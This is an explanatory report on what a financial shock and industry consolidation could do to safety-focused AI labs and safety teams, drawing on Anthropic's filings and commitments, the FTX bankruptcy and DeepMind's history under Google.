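# What happens to safety-focused AI labs and safety teams when a crisis forces consolidation

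## What are safety-focused labs and safety teams, and what can consolidation do to them?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems also employ people to work out how those systems could do harm and to make that harm less likely. A few of these companies say that safety is the reason they exist. All of them need very large amounts of money, mostly for the specialised chips and data centres they use to train and run their models. When money becomes scarce, weaker companies close, sell parts of themselves or accept help from stronger ones. This process, called consolidation, leaves the industry with fewer and larger firms.

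Some busts help newcomers. After the dot-com crash of 2000, they bought internet fibre at bargain prices, and the fibre lasted for decades. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, doubts that an AI crash would help small firms as much. He argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* that AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years. A glut of cheap three-year-old chips would not help a newcomer much against technology giants that can afford the latest ones. If he is right, a shock would tend to push AI work towards the firms that are already largest.

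A safety-focused lab is an AI developer that states safety as its founding purpose and has no parent company. The clearest current example is Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic tells investors that it exists to secure the benefits of AI and mitigate its risks. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors.

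Labs describe themselves as safety-focused, and people dispute how much the label is worth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the company used the filing to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Such filings are a poor guide to conduct, good or bad, because lawyers draft them with shareholder lawsuits in mind. Sincere or not, a safety-focused lab is distinct in that no parent company can overrule the people who run it.

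A safety team is a group of staff whose main job is to study, test for or reduce harms from their employer's systems. Most large developers have at least one. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, employs researchers who work on the safety and alignment of its models, but Google earns most of its money from advertising, and its executives have the last word on budgets and products. Anthropic has safety teams too. If a larger firm bought it, those researchers might keep doing the same work, but they would have a new layer of management above them that had never committed to Anthropic's founding purpose.

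### What safety teams do

Some of the work is testing models before release. Staff and outside experts try to get a new model to do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a pathogen, breaking into a computer network, or carrying out long tasks that nobody authorised. They also attack the model's safeguards to see how much effort it takes to get past a refusal. The company learns from the results how dangerous the model could be if people misused it or if it acted without human direction.

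Alignment research is longer-term work. It aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, even in situations the developers didn't foresee or when nobody is watching. Researchers train models in different ways and compare how they behave, or examine a model's internal calculations for signs of what produced an answer. Much of this requires the company's strongest models and a lot of computing power, so researchers who lose access to either may keep their jobs but be unable to do the important part of their work.

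Other staff write and apply the rules for release. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level of ability. These staff draft the policy, judge whether a test result shows that a model has reached that level, and make a recommendation to whoever decides.

Safety teams also deal with misuse, which continues for as long as a product is on sale. They build filters that catch dangerous requests, investigate accounts that seem to belong to fraudsters or hostile governments, and ban users.

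A new owner would probably not treat these kinds of work equally. A firm that sells a chatbot to millions of people has commercial and legal reasons to stop criminals from using it, whoever owns the firm. Any benefit from alignment research comes later, and much of it goes to people who are not customers, so the research is easier to cut in a bad year.

### The forms of absorption

Absorption is any transaction that moves a lab's people, models or control into a larger firm, whether or not it is legally a merger. It often involves a change of control, in which decisive voting power or ownership passes to a new party.

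In a **merger**, the two companies become one legal entity, or the buyer acquires all of the lab's shares and keeps it as a subsidiary. Either way, the buyer gets the lab's models and other property, along with its debts, contracts and pending lawsuits. The staff stay employed until the new owner decides otherwise.

In a **purchase of assets**, the buyer can take the model weights (the numbers a model learned in training, which for practical purposes are the model), the code and the chips without buying the company itself. In the United States, the buyer makes job offers to the staff it wants, while in Britain and the European Union, employment contracts usually move with the business. Most obligations that the buyer did not agree to take on stay with the seller.

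In a **licence-and-hire deal**, a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Both firms can then use the technology, and the start-up keeps its legal obligations. *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) calls this a "reverse-acquihire" (an acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly for its people) and dates the trend to 2024. The deal appeals to the large firm because it brings most of the benefits of an acquisition while avoiding the antitrust review that a merger would ordinarily face. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, has since announced an investigation into the practice.

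A deal from August 2026 illustrates how consolidation can work. Poolside, a start-up that builds AI models for writing software, had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips. It failed and lost the cluster, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026). The following August, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software it used to build its models. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia would also offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and invest $1 billion in what remained of the company. The three founders stayed. Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", and that it planned to pass the $6 billion on to them by the end of 2027.

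Poolside was never a safety-focused lab, but a similar deal could split one up, because the buyer chooses which employees to hire. If it wants the people who build models, the safety team may stay behind in a smaller company. That company would still have to keep its promises to customers and regulators with fewer staff, while the buyer would gain the know-how without taking on those promises.

Some of the remaining companies suffer more than others. Siegel Singh writes that these deals often hollow out the company left behind, and cites Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. After Meta made such a deal with Scale in 2025, OpenAI and Google, Scale's largest client, ended their contracts because they feared their proprietary information would reach a competitor. Nvidia's earlier deal with the chip start-up Groq suggests the same. Nvidia paid $20 billion for Groq's technology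 and top engineers, and eight months later investors valued the continuing company at $3.5 billion. By contrast, what remained of Poolside was valued at $12 billion before Nvidia's new investment, twice the price of the licence. Nvidia invested in both companies at those valuations, so neither figure is a disinterested estimate.

In a **rescue by a strategic investor**, a shareholder that is also a supplier, customer or competitor, such as a cloud company, provides cash, credit or computing power to a lab in trouble. The lab keeps its staff, models and obligations, so there may be no formal transfer, but the investor gains influence. That influence can come from votes, board seats, vetoes written into the financing, or the lab's knowledge that it could not run its models without the investor's data centres.

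Anthropic already has shareholders of this type. *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (Randall, 2026) reports that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold large stakes in Anthropic and are also its main cloud providers. Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of such stakes by having its strategic partners mostly hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. This restricts their influence through voting, but Anthropic still depends on the computers it rents from them.

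The last form is a **sale in bankruptcy**. In the United States, a court can approve a sale that gives the buyer the models and other property free of most earlier claims. The buyer decides what job offers, if any, to make to staff. The old obligations mostly stay with the bankrupt company, whose creditors share the proceeds. A bankruptcy sale is the most formal kind of distressed sale, which is any sale by a company that cannot meet its obligations or is about to run out of money. Mergers, asset purchases and licence-and-hire deals can also be distressed sales, and a seller in that position has little leverage to bargain for the future of its safety team.

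### Four outcomes, and why they come apart

To ask whether safety work "survived" a takeover is to ask several things at once. Four outcomes are worth following separately.

| Outcome | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Survival of the team | Whether a distinct group with safety as its main job still exists a year or two later |
| People and computing power | Headcount, and how much of the firm's computing power safety researchers can use |
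| Release authority | Who can delay, change or stop the release of a model, and whether they have ever done so |
| Freedom to publish | Whether researchers can release findings, including awkward ones, without a commercial veto |

A safety team can lose its headcount, its release authority or its freedom to publish without losing the other two, because different people in a company control them. Headcount depends on the budget, and release authority (the formal or practical power to delay, change or stop a release) depends on the chain of command. Lawyers and communications staff who have no view on the research itself often decide what the team can publish.

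Suppose a lab has a safety team of 50, whose head reports to the chief executive and can delay a launch. A large firm buys the lab, expands the team to 150 and triples its computing power. It also moves the team three levels down, under an executive whose bonus depends on shipping products on time. The team now has more staff and computing power, but its head is told launch dates by email and can no longer delay them.

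The opposite can also happen. A new owner might dissolve the team and spread its members across the product groups, where some of them could well have more effect on product design than before. No one would lose their job, but the company would no longer have a group responsible for objecting.

Even a single outcome can be hard to interpret. A safety team's computing power may double while its share of the company's total falls by half, and which of those matters depends on whether the dangers grow with the models. A formal veto that has never been used may give a team less influence than a chief executive who listens to it. A drop in publications may mean that managers are suppressing bad news, or that researchers have sensibly stopped publishing details that would help someone build a weapon.

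Outsiders can count papers and departures, and sometimes staff. They seldom learn who argued against a launch and lost, so the public record is thinnest on the outcome that probably matters most for public safety.

### The market in late 2026

This matters in practice because money became much harder to raise for parts of the industry in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index weighted heavily towards technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. On 5 November it fell 5.52 per cent, its largest drop in 19 months, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). The main index of chipmakers' shares lost 15.4 per cent in October and 11.7 per cent in November, a quarter of its value in two months. It had last fallen by more than 10 per cent in each of two consecutive months in 2008, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks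 Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Even so, the index was still up by a third for the year.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about higher interest rates, the return on AI spending, and the possibility that the Democratic Party's midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres. The strain was worst among smaller firms that rent out computing power for AI. Shares in two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their value within a month, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high.

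In the middle of this, Anthropic went public at $83 a share, and trading began on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion, the most any listing has raised. A group of suppliers and competitors, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. The price dropped below $83 within days and then recovered. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.4 per cent after reports that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20 per cent below its own forecast. Anthropic's shares rose more than 4 per cent that day to a new high, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

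The best-known safety-focused lab raised a record sum during a rout. Many AI and infrastructure companies have postponed their own listings until 2027, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Until then, they will have to rely on the cash they have or on what lenders, private investors and larger partners will provide.

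## Would a financial shock force safety-focused labs to sell?

A lab that cannot raise new money can usually keep operating for a while. How long depends on its cash, its customers and the spending it has already committed to. These commitments can be enormous because AI developers book computing power years before they know whether they will need it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a lab that books too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one that books too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a growth rate near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

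### From shock to sale

A lab that spends more than it earns is in danger as soon as investors withdraw, even if its products sell well. Investors balked in October 2026 when Firmus, an Australian company that rents out AI chips, tried to list its shares at a value of $30 billion, more than 500 times its annual revenue. The listing collapsed, as Scherer (2026) recounts in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*.

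Anthropic would still owe its computing suppliers large sums in a financial shock. It has agreed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, under contracts that end between 2033 and 2036. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage". It can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it. Its customers have made few such commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Much of its revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

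Next, the lab cuts its costs, though minimum payments make this harder. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 essay on an AI safety forum, expected cuts to be fairly easy because a company can reduce its spending on training and research at short notice. But a lab that cancels an alignment experiment still pays for the chips the experiment would have used, and gains only if it can use those chips to serve paying customers. Safety researchers are therefore most likely to lose computing power when demand is strong and chips are scarce. If customers have left, there may be chips to spare, but the lab still saves money by laying off the researchers.

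Safety work is first put at risk at this stage, before any acquisition. Testing is at risk too, because a lab that holds back a model for another month of tests gives up a month of sales, which is harder to do when it is short of cash.

If the cuts are not enough, the lab has to borrow or find a new investor. In a crash, the most likely source is a company that already sells it computing power, because that company has a large contract to protect. Safety work is again at risk, because the lab's managers may concede things in the negotiation that they would otherwise have kept. If they cannot agree on terms with anyone, the lab is sold for whatever buyers will pay, or it fails.

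The steps can also reinforce each other. Another reader of the essay described a loop in which models improve slowly, investors stop funding labs, labs cut costs, and models improve even more slowly.

### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic's final prospectus gives enough figures for a rough test. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its November listing and the private share sale alongside it. Of its roughly $900 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. At that rate, the new money alone would cover about 20 months of payments.

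But the payments rise after the first year. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of the total is due before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's payments leaves about $381 billion for the next three and a quarter years, an average of $117 billion a year. On that schedule, the new money runs out after about 17 months.

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion, which brings the total to about $248 billion. The company also roughly breaks even. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

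The table combines these figures. Its last two rows also include about $23 billion a year of other running costs, based on the third-quarter rate excluding computing and the donation charges.

| Money at the start | Revenue | Computing payments | Lasts from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $117 billion | None | Stay at first-year rate | About 20 months |
| $117 billion | None | Rise as scheduled | About 17 months |
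| $248 billion | None | Rise as scheduled | About 30 months |
| $248 billion | Half the third-quarter rate | Rise as scheduled | About 33 months |
| $248 billion | Third-quarter rate, no growth | Rise as scheduled | About 49 months |

These rough calculations ignore tax, interest and staff pay in shares. They also assume that Anthropic signs no new contracts, though Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing power than it has booked. Still, Anthropic could lose half its revenue overnight and have money until about the middle of 2029. Its lenders and partners would react long before the money ran out, but a sudden shock is unlikely to force a sale within a year.

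A long period of slow growth is the greater danger. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second, the first time the quarterly gain had shrunk, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In their two scenarios, revenue for the next four quarters is $81.7 billion if the slowdown continues and $193.6 billion if growth keeps to the third quarter's pace. The commitments due in the first year equal 87 per cent of revenue in the slower scenario and 37 per cent in the faster one.

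Some of the commitments may never come due. An earlier version of the filing put $213.8 billion of the total under contracts that either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or allow cancellation. Only $4.3 billion of that was due in the first year, so avoiding those payments would be little help in an immediate crisis.

Scherer is more pessimistic. He calls the commitments a form of off-balance-sheet debt, worth more than 25 times Anthropic's annual revenue. At the third quarter's revenue pace, the multiple is closer to 13. Anthropic also gets computing power for its money, while a borrower repaying an old loan gets nothing new. But he is right that a fixed bill works much like debt when sales fall.

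### What the suppliers could demand

Seven companies bought the $26 billion of non-voting shares that Anthropic sold alongside its listing. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, and the chipmaker AMD paid $2.5 billion. Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft paid $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC paid $500 million, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*. These shares make up 2.37 per cent of the company. Amazon did not take part, but its earlier investments give it 14.6 per cent. Google has 13.4 per cent in all.

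Some of this was money Anthropic already had a claim on. According to Zinner, Google's purchase used up half of a $20 billion line of finance that Google had promised earlier, and AMD's purchase counted towards a similar promise. Anthropic exchanged $12.5 billion of conditional support for cash, which makes it safer now but leaves it with less to draw on later.

The suppliers' shares carry no votes, so the suppliers have little power as shareholders. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Google could not use its shares to dismiss Amodei or close a safety team, but it could sell them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that such shares generally gain votes when an unrelated buyer acquires them, though the founders would still hold a majority of the vote.

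They can do much more as creditors and landlords. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can insist on their minimum payments. Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125 billion over five years, has rights if Anthropic doesn't pay the rent. Amazon still holds roughly $5.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that have not yet converted into shares. If any remain unconverted when they mature, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their other contracts.

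They can also hold back new money. Google's remaining $10 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if that revenue misses its target. The money is therefore hardest to get when sales are falling. Delaying a model out of caution could also put the money at risk, since a delayed model brings in less revenue towards the target. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

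The terms Zinner describes concern money and capacity, and he found no sign that a supplier had used them to pressure Anthropic. In a crisis, however, a supplier could offer to postpone a bill in return for something its contract doesn't give it, such as exclusive use of a model or a board seat. Anthropic could refuse as long as it had another way to pay.

Anthropic would have some bargaining power. Google would lose a customer worth at least $114.5 billion if Anthropic failed, which gives Google a reason to be patient. Anthropic can also leave its contracts with SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Those contracts would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. But SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic could lose the capacity while still needing it.

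A crash would probably also reduce Anthropic's choice of suppliers. The analyst Nick Patience wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic could end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which had missed a deadline to secure a lease. Another contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on the supplier Nscale finding finance. If firms like these drop out, Anthropic will have smaller bills but will depend more on Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Patience argues that these three already have considerable influence over its costs.

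### Labs with little or no revenue

Few safety-focused labs have as many customers as Anthropic, and Safe Superintelligence planned to have none for years. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 to build a safe AI system far more capable than people, and to release no products until it had done so. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and its investors, including Alphabet and Nvidia, valued it at $32 billion.

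Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and Sutskever refused. Daniel Gross, one of the three co-founders and then the chief executive, left for Meta soon afterwards, and Sutskever took over his job.

A lab like this has no sales to lose in a slump. With a small staff and modest computing contracts, it could also shrink and wait, which Anthropic could not do because it owes long-term minimum payments. But when its cash runs low, it can turn only to investors. If it had $3 billion and spent $1 billion a year, it would need new money within three years, whatever the state of the market, and it would have research to show investors but no revenue. Even Poolside, which had a product, lost its chip cluster after missing a single fundraising deadline.

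Managers at a large company can cut the safety team and keep the rest, but the founders of a small lab whose whole research programme is about safety would have to give up that programme or sell it along with everything else. A buyer could then decide how much of the safety research to continue.

### The collapse of FTX

The closest thing to a real test came from outside the AI industry, in November 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a follower of effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and reducing the risks of advanced AI was one of its causes. In 2021 FTX and its sister company Alameda paid $500 million for about 8 per cent of Anthropic.

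FTX also gave money away through the Future Fund, which started in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). AI safety was one of its main interests, but it also funded other work, including a $10 million grant to a vaccine start-up.

On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the Future Fund's staff announced their resignation the same day. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of press reports (ABI, 2023), some researchers at leading universities never received money they had been promised, while others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to. Grantees who had hired people or turned down other work because they were promised a grant had little protection.

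Grants already paid out were also at risk. American law lets a bankrupt company reclaim some payments it made before it failed, known as clawback, so that creditors can share the money. In October 2023 FTX asked a court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group. FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the group in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX's new managers eventually recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits of all kinds without suing them. They concluded that pursuing the smallest gifts would cost more than it brought in.

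Anthropic itself came through FTX's bankruptcy well. FTX had bought shares, so Anthropic did not have to return the money. The bankrupt estate had to sell those shares to repay FTX's customers, and a judge gave permission in February 2024. By then the stake was 7.84 per cent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*.

Anthropic had some influence over who could buy. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had the right to challenge potential investors but took no part in the sale talks. Anthropic ruled out Saudi money, and one source said its executives had cited national security. They did not plan to object to funds from the United Arab Emirates. Amazon and Alphabet stayed out because the bankers were assembling a group of new investors.

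The estate sold the shares in two parts. First, 24 buyers agreed to pay $884 million for two-thirds of the stake. ATIC, an Abu Dhabi investment company, took $500 million of that and the trading firm Jane Street took $100 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. Funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares. About two months later the estate sold the rest for $452 million, and the venture capital fund G Squared bought the largest portion, as Bitcoinist reported. FTX's creditors got more than $1.3 billion for an investment that had cost $500 million.

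Control of Anthropic did not change, because the shares carried no votes and even ATIC ended up with only about 3 per cent of the company. The exclusion of Saudi Arabia may also have looked broader than it was. In September 2025 Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a significant investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

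This case offers little reassurance. The estate was selling during an AI boom, with sovereign funds competing for the shares, so it could respect Anthropic's wishes and still make a large profit. If the AI market itself had crashed, the only bidder might have been a cloud company. FTX also had no votes as a shareholder, so its failure removed a source of money without affecting the lab's management.

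In the longer term, FTX's collapse may have changed who Anthropic depended on. Anthropic had relied on a sympathetic donor, and afterwards it came to rely on its suppliers, Google and Amazon, through financing agreements that date from 2023 and 2024. It would probably have needed their money and chips even if FTX had survived.

### Who would absorb whom

The most common forecast is that large firms will buy cheaply. In a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson expected a loss of confidence in AI to produce something like a fire sale, in which technology giants pick up people and inventions and become more dominant. In October 2026, Elon Musk similarly predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among smaller firms that rent out AI chips, though SpaceX also sells computing power and would gain if those rivals failed.

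Large firms have done such deals before. Olson points to Microsoft's $650 million deal with the start-up Inflection in 2024, and to Google's deals with Character.AI for $2.7 billion and Windsurf for $2.4 billion. All of these happened while money was plentiful, so they are weak evidence of what buyers would do in a crash, when their own shares would be falling too. Nvidia, an obvious rescuer, has already become more careful. In November 2026 it described its support for the smaller chip-renting firms as "disciplined and selective", according to Patience.

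The forecast fits small labs best. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its listing price, and that price would have to fall very far before the company was cheap. A rescue with conditions attached is more plausible than an outright purchase.

A rival forecast is that well-funded safety labs will outlast weaker competitors. Anthropic's record listing during a rout and the cash it now holds support this forecast. Some replies to the 2025 essay add that a glut of chips would make computing power cheap for the survivors, though that would help a lab that rents by the month more than one that has agreed to minimum payments until 2036. The forecast is also based on a single company, whose strength comes from selling coding tools and other services to businesses, and its accounts offer no evidence that a lab survives because it cares about safety.

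*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* itself makes a third prediction, that a crash would give campaigners an opening to win binding rules. Labs would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste. The essay also argues that safety staff who had hoped to influence the labs from inside would lose their position.

Part of the essay's case is out of date. It described OpenAI and Anthropic as each losing more than $5 billion a year, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The essay also concedes that after a crash, people would be more inclined to laugh at warnings about powerful AI, because the technology would seem to have failed.

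FTX's collapse hurt the non-profits that depended on its gifts far more than it hurt Anthropic. A fall in AI shares could similarly hurt campaign groups whose donors made their money in the industry, leaving them short of staff just as politicians became willing to listen. Politics also seemed to affect AI shares in November 2026, when investors sold them because they feared that newly elected politicians would slow the building of data centres.

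## What became of DeepMind's safety work and independence under Google?

DeepMind has spent longer inside a large firm than any other safety-minded lab. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. They thought such a system could be dangerous, and when Google bought the company in 2014 they bargained over who would control it. Google paid an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. 9to5Google wrote that DeepMind could have stayed independent, but that Google could offer cash and computing power.

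### What Google promised in 2014

News reports at the time said that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as a condition of the purchase. Five years later, *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for the magazine 1843, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which both companies signed before the sale. The agreement barred Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. A source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. Google has never published a list of members.

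This was an unusually strong promise from a buyer, but it applied to a technology that did not exist. Someone would also have to decide when a system counted as AGI, and Google had a strong incentive to say that none did yet. Decisions about patient records, chatbots and military contracts came up much sooner, and the agreement, as Hodson described it, did not cover them. TIME reported in 2024 that the founders had obtained a separate promise that Google would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

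Little is known about the board's work. One meeting took place in 2015 at the offices of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and the guests included Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. Both men helped to launch OpenAI, a direct competitor, later that year. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, presents this as a betrayal. According to *Book review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the two listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard "to double-cross" Hassabis. The safety board in Mallaby's account may or may not be the Ethics Board in the contract.

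The episode suggests that any lab that wants outside overseers may struggle to find suitable ones. In 2015, few outsiders understood advanced AI well enough to judge DeepMind's plans, and some of those who did wanted to build it themselves.

In October 2017 DeepMind also launched an "ethics and society" unit to study how new technologies affect the public, as *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) reported. The unit had no authority over how Google used DeepMind's work.

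### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

The first safeguard publicly known to disappear was a panel of nine unpaid outsiders, whom DeepMind had appointed in 2016 to scrutinise its health division and publish a report each year. DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital trust in London had developed Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing. The trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the way it shared them had broken the law. DeepMind said it would never link patient data to Google accounts or products.

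These reviewers were much more open than the Ethics Board. Their names were public, and they had a small budget to commission their own investigations. In their second report, in June 2018, they asked what would stop Alphabet from ordering DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do. They urged the division to entrench its separation so that its commitments would last.

Five months later, Google announced that it would take over the Streams team as part of a new division, Google Health. The review panel ended. Google said the panel had suited a British entity but was unlikely to be the right structure for a global effort.

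Contracts with the hospitals still limited what Google could do with the records, so the takeover did not in itself break the promise about patient data. But patients lost the independent review panel, the group most likely to notice if Google did break it. DeepMind had created the panel voluntarily, and neither its members nor the hospitals had a legal right to keep it.

### The talks that ended in 2021

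DeepMind's leaders also sought a safeguard that would be harder for Google to remove. For years they negotiated for an independent legal structure, similar to that of a non-profit, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, the Wall Street Journal reported the following month.

DeepMind had little leverage by then. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from its research, according to The Verge's article on the talks, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet forgave £1.1 billion of its debt. DeepMind has since become profitable, with a net profit of £174 million on revenue of £1.33 billion in 2024. But most of that revenue comes from other parts of Alphabet, so its profit still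 depends on what its owner chooses to pay.

The founders had more bargaining power in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell. After the sale they could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the company, its code and most of its staff. A lab that wants legal independence from a buyer would do well to secure it before the sale.

### The merger with Google Brain

Until 2023 DeepMind was mainly a research organisation and could hold back a product. It built a chatbot called Sparrow in 2022 but did not release it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google came under intense pressure to respond.

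In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", according to Fortune (2023). Google put Hassabis in charge and said his group's research would help power its next products. In a memo published by Google DeepMind, Hassabis told staff that the changes would help them develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly".

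The merger gave DeepMind's founders control of more people and computers than they had ever had. It also made them responsible for Gemini, the family of models that Google's AI products depend on. Safety researchers now worked in the same organisation as the people building Google's strongest models, but those people were under pressure to catch up with competitors and meet launch dates.

In April 2024 Google moved Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. Google DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews its work, and an AGI Safety Council led by Legg. Both councils deliberate in private, so outsiders cannot tell how often either has delayed a model or asked for changes.

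Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published its first safety report on the model. Google maintained that experimental versions did not need a full report. In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay, according to a headline on Fortune's *Google DeepMind* news page. The delay doesn't prove that Google skipped its tests, but it meant that people were using the model before they could see the results.

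### What researchers may publish and say

DeepMind built its reputation on published research, but competition gave it a reason to publish less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind replied that it does not block papers about security flaws and that the new rules spared researchers from working on papers that would never be approved.

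These accounts come from anonymous sources, and a six-month delay is not a ban. But papers comparing Gemini's safety with that of its rivals give the public information it cannot get elsewhere, and they are the papers a commercial veto is most likely to block.

Staff also face limits on what they can say outside papers. Many signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, as a condition of their jobs. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation, Wilkins (2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause in 2026. One employee said that even if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

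British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but the protection is narrower for disclosures to a journalist than to a regulator. A researcher whose only concern is that a model was released too early may not be protected. The clause could therefore discourage people from speaking even if Google never sues anyone.

### A military contract and a new chief

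In February 2025 Google removed a commitment in its AI principles that ruled out applications likely to cause harm. In April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, and that union members at DeepMind tried to make Google stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries.

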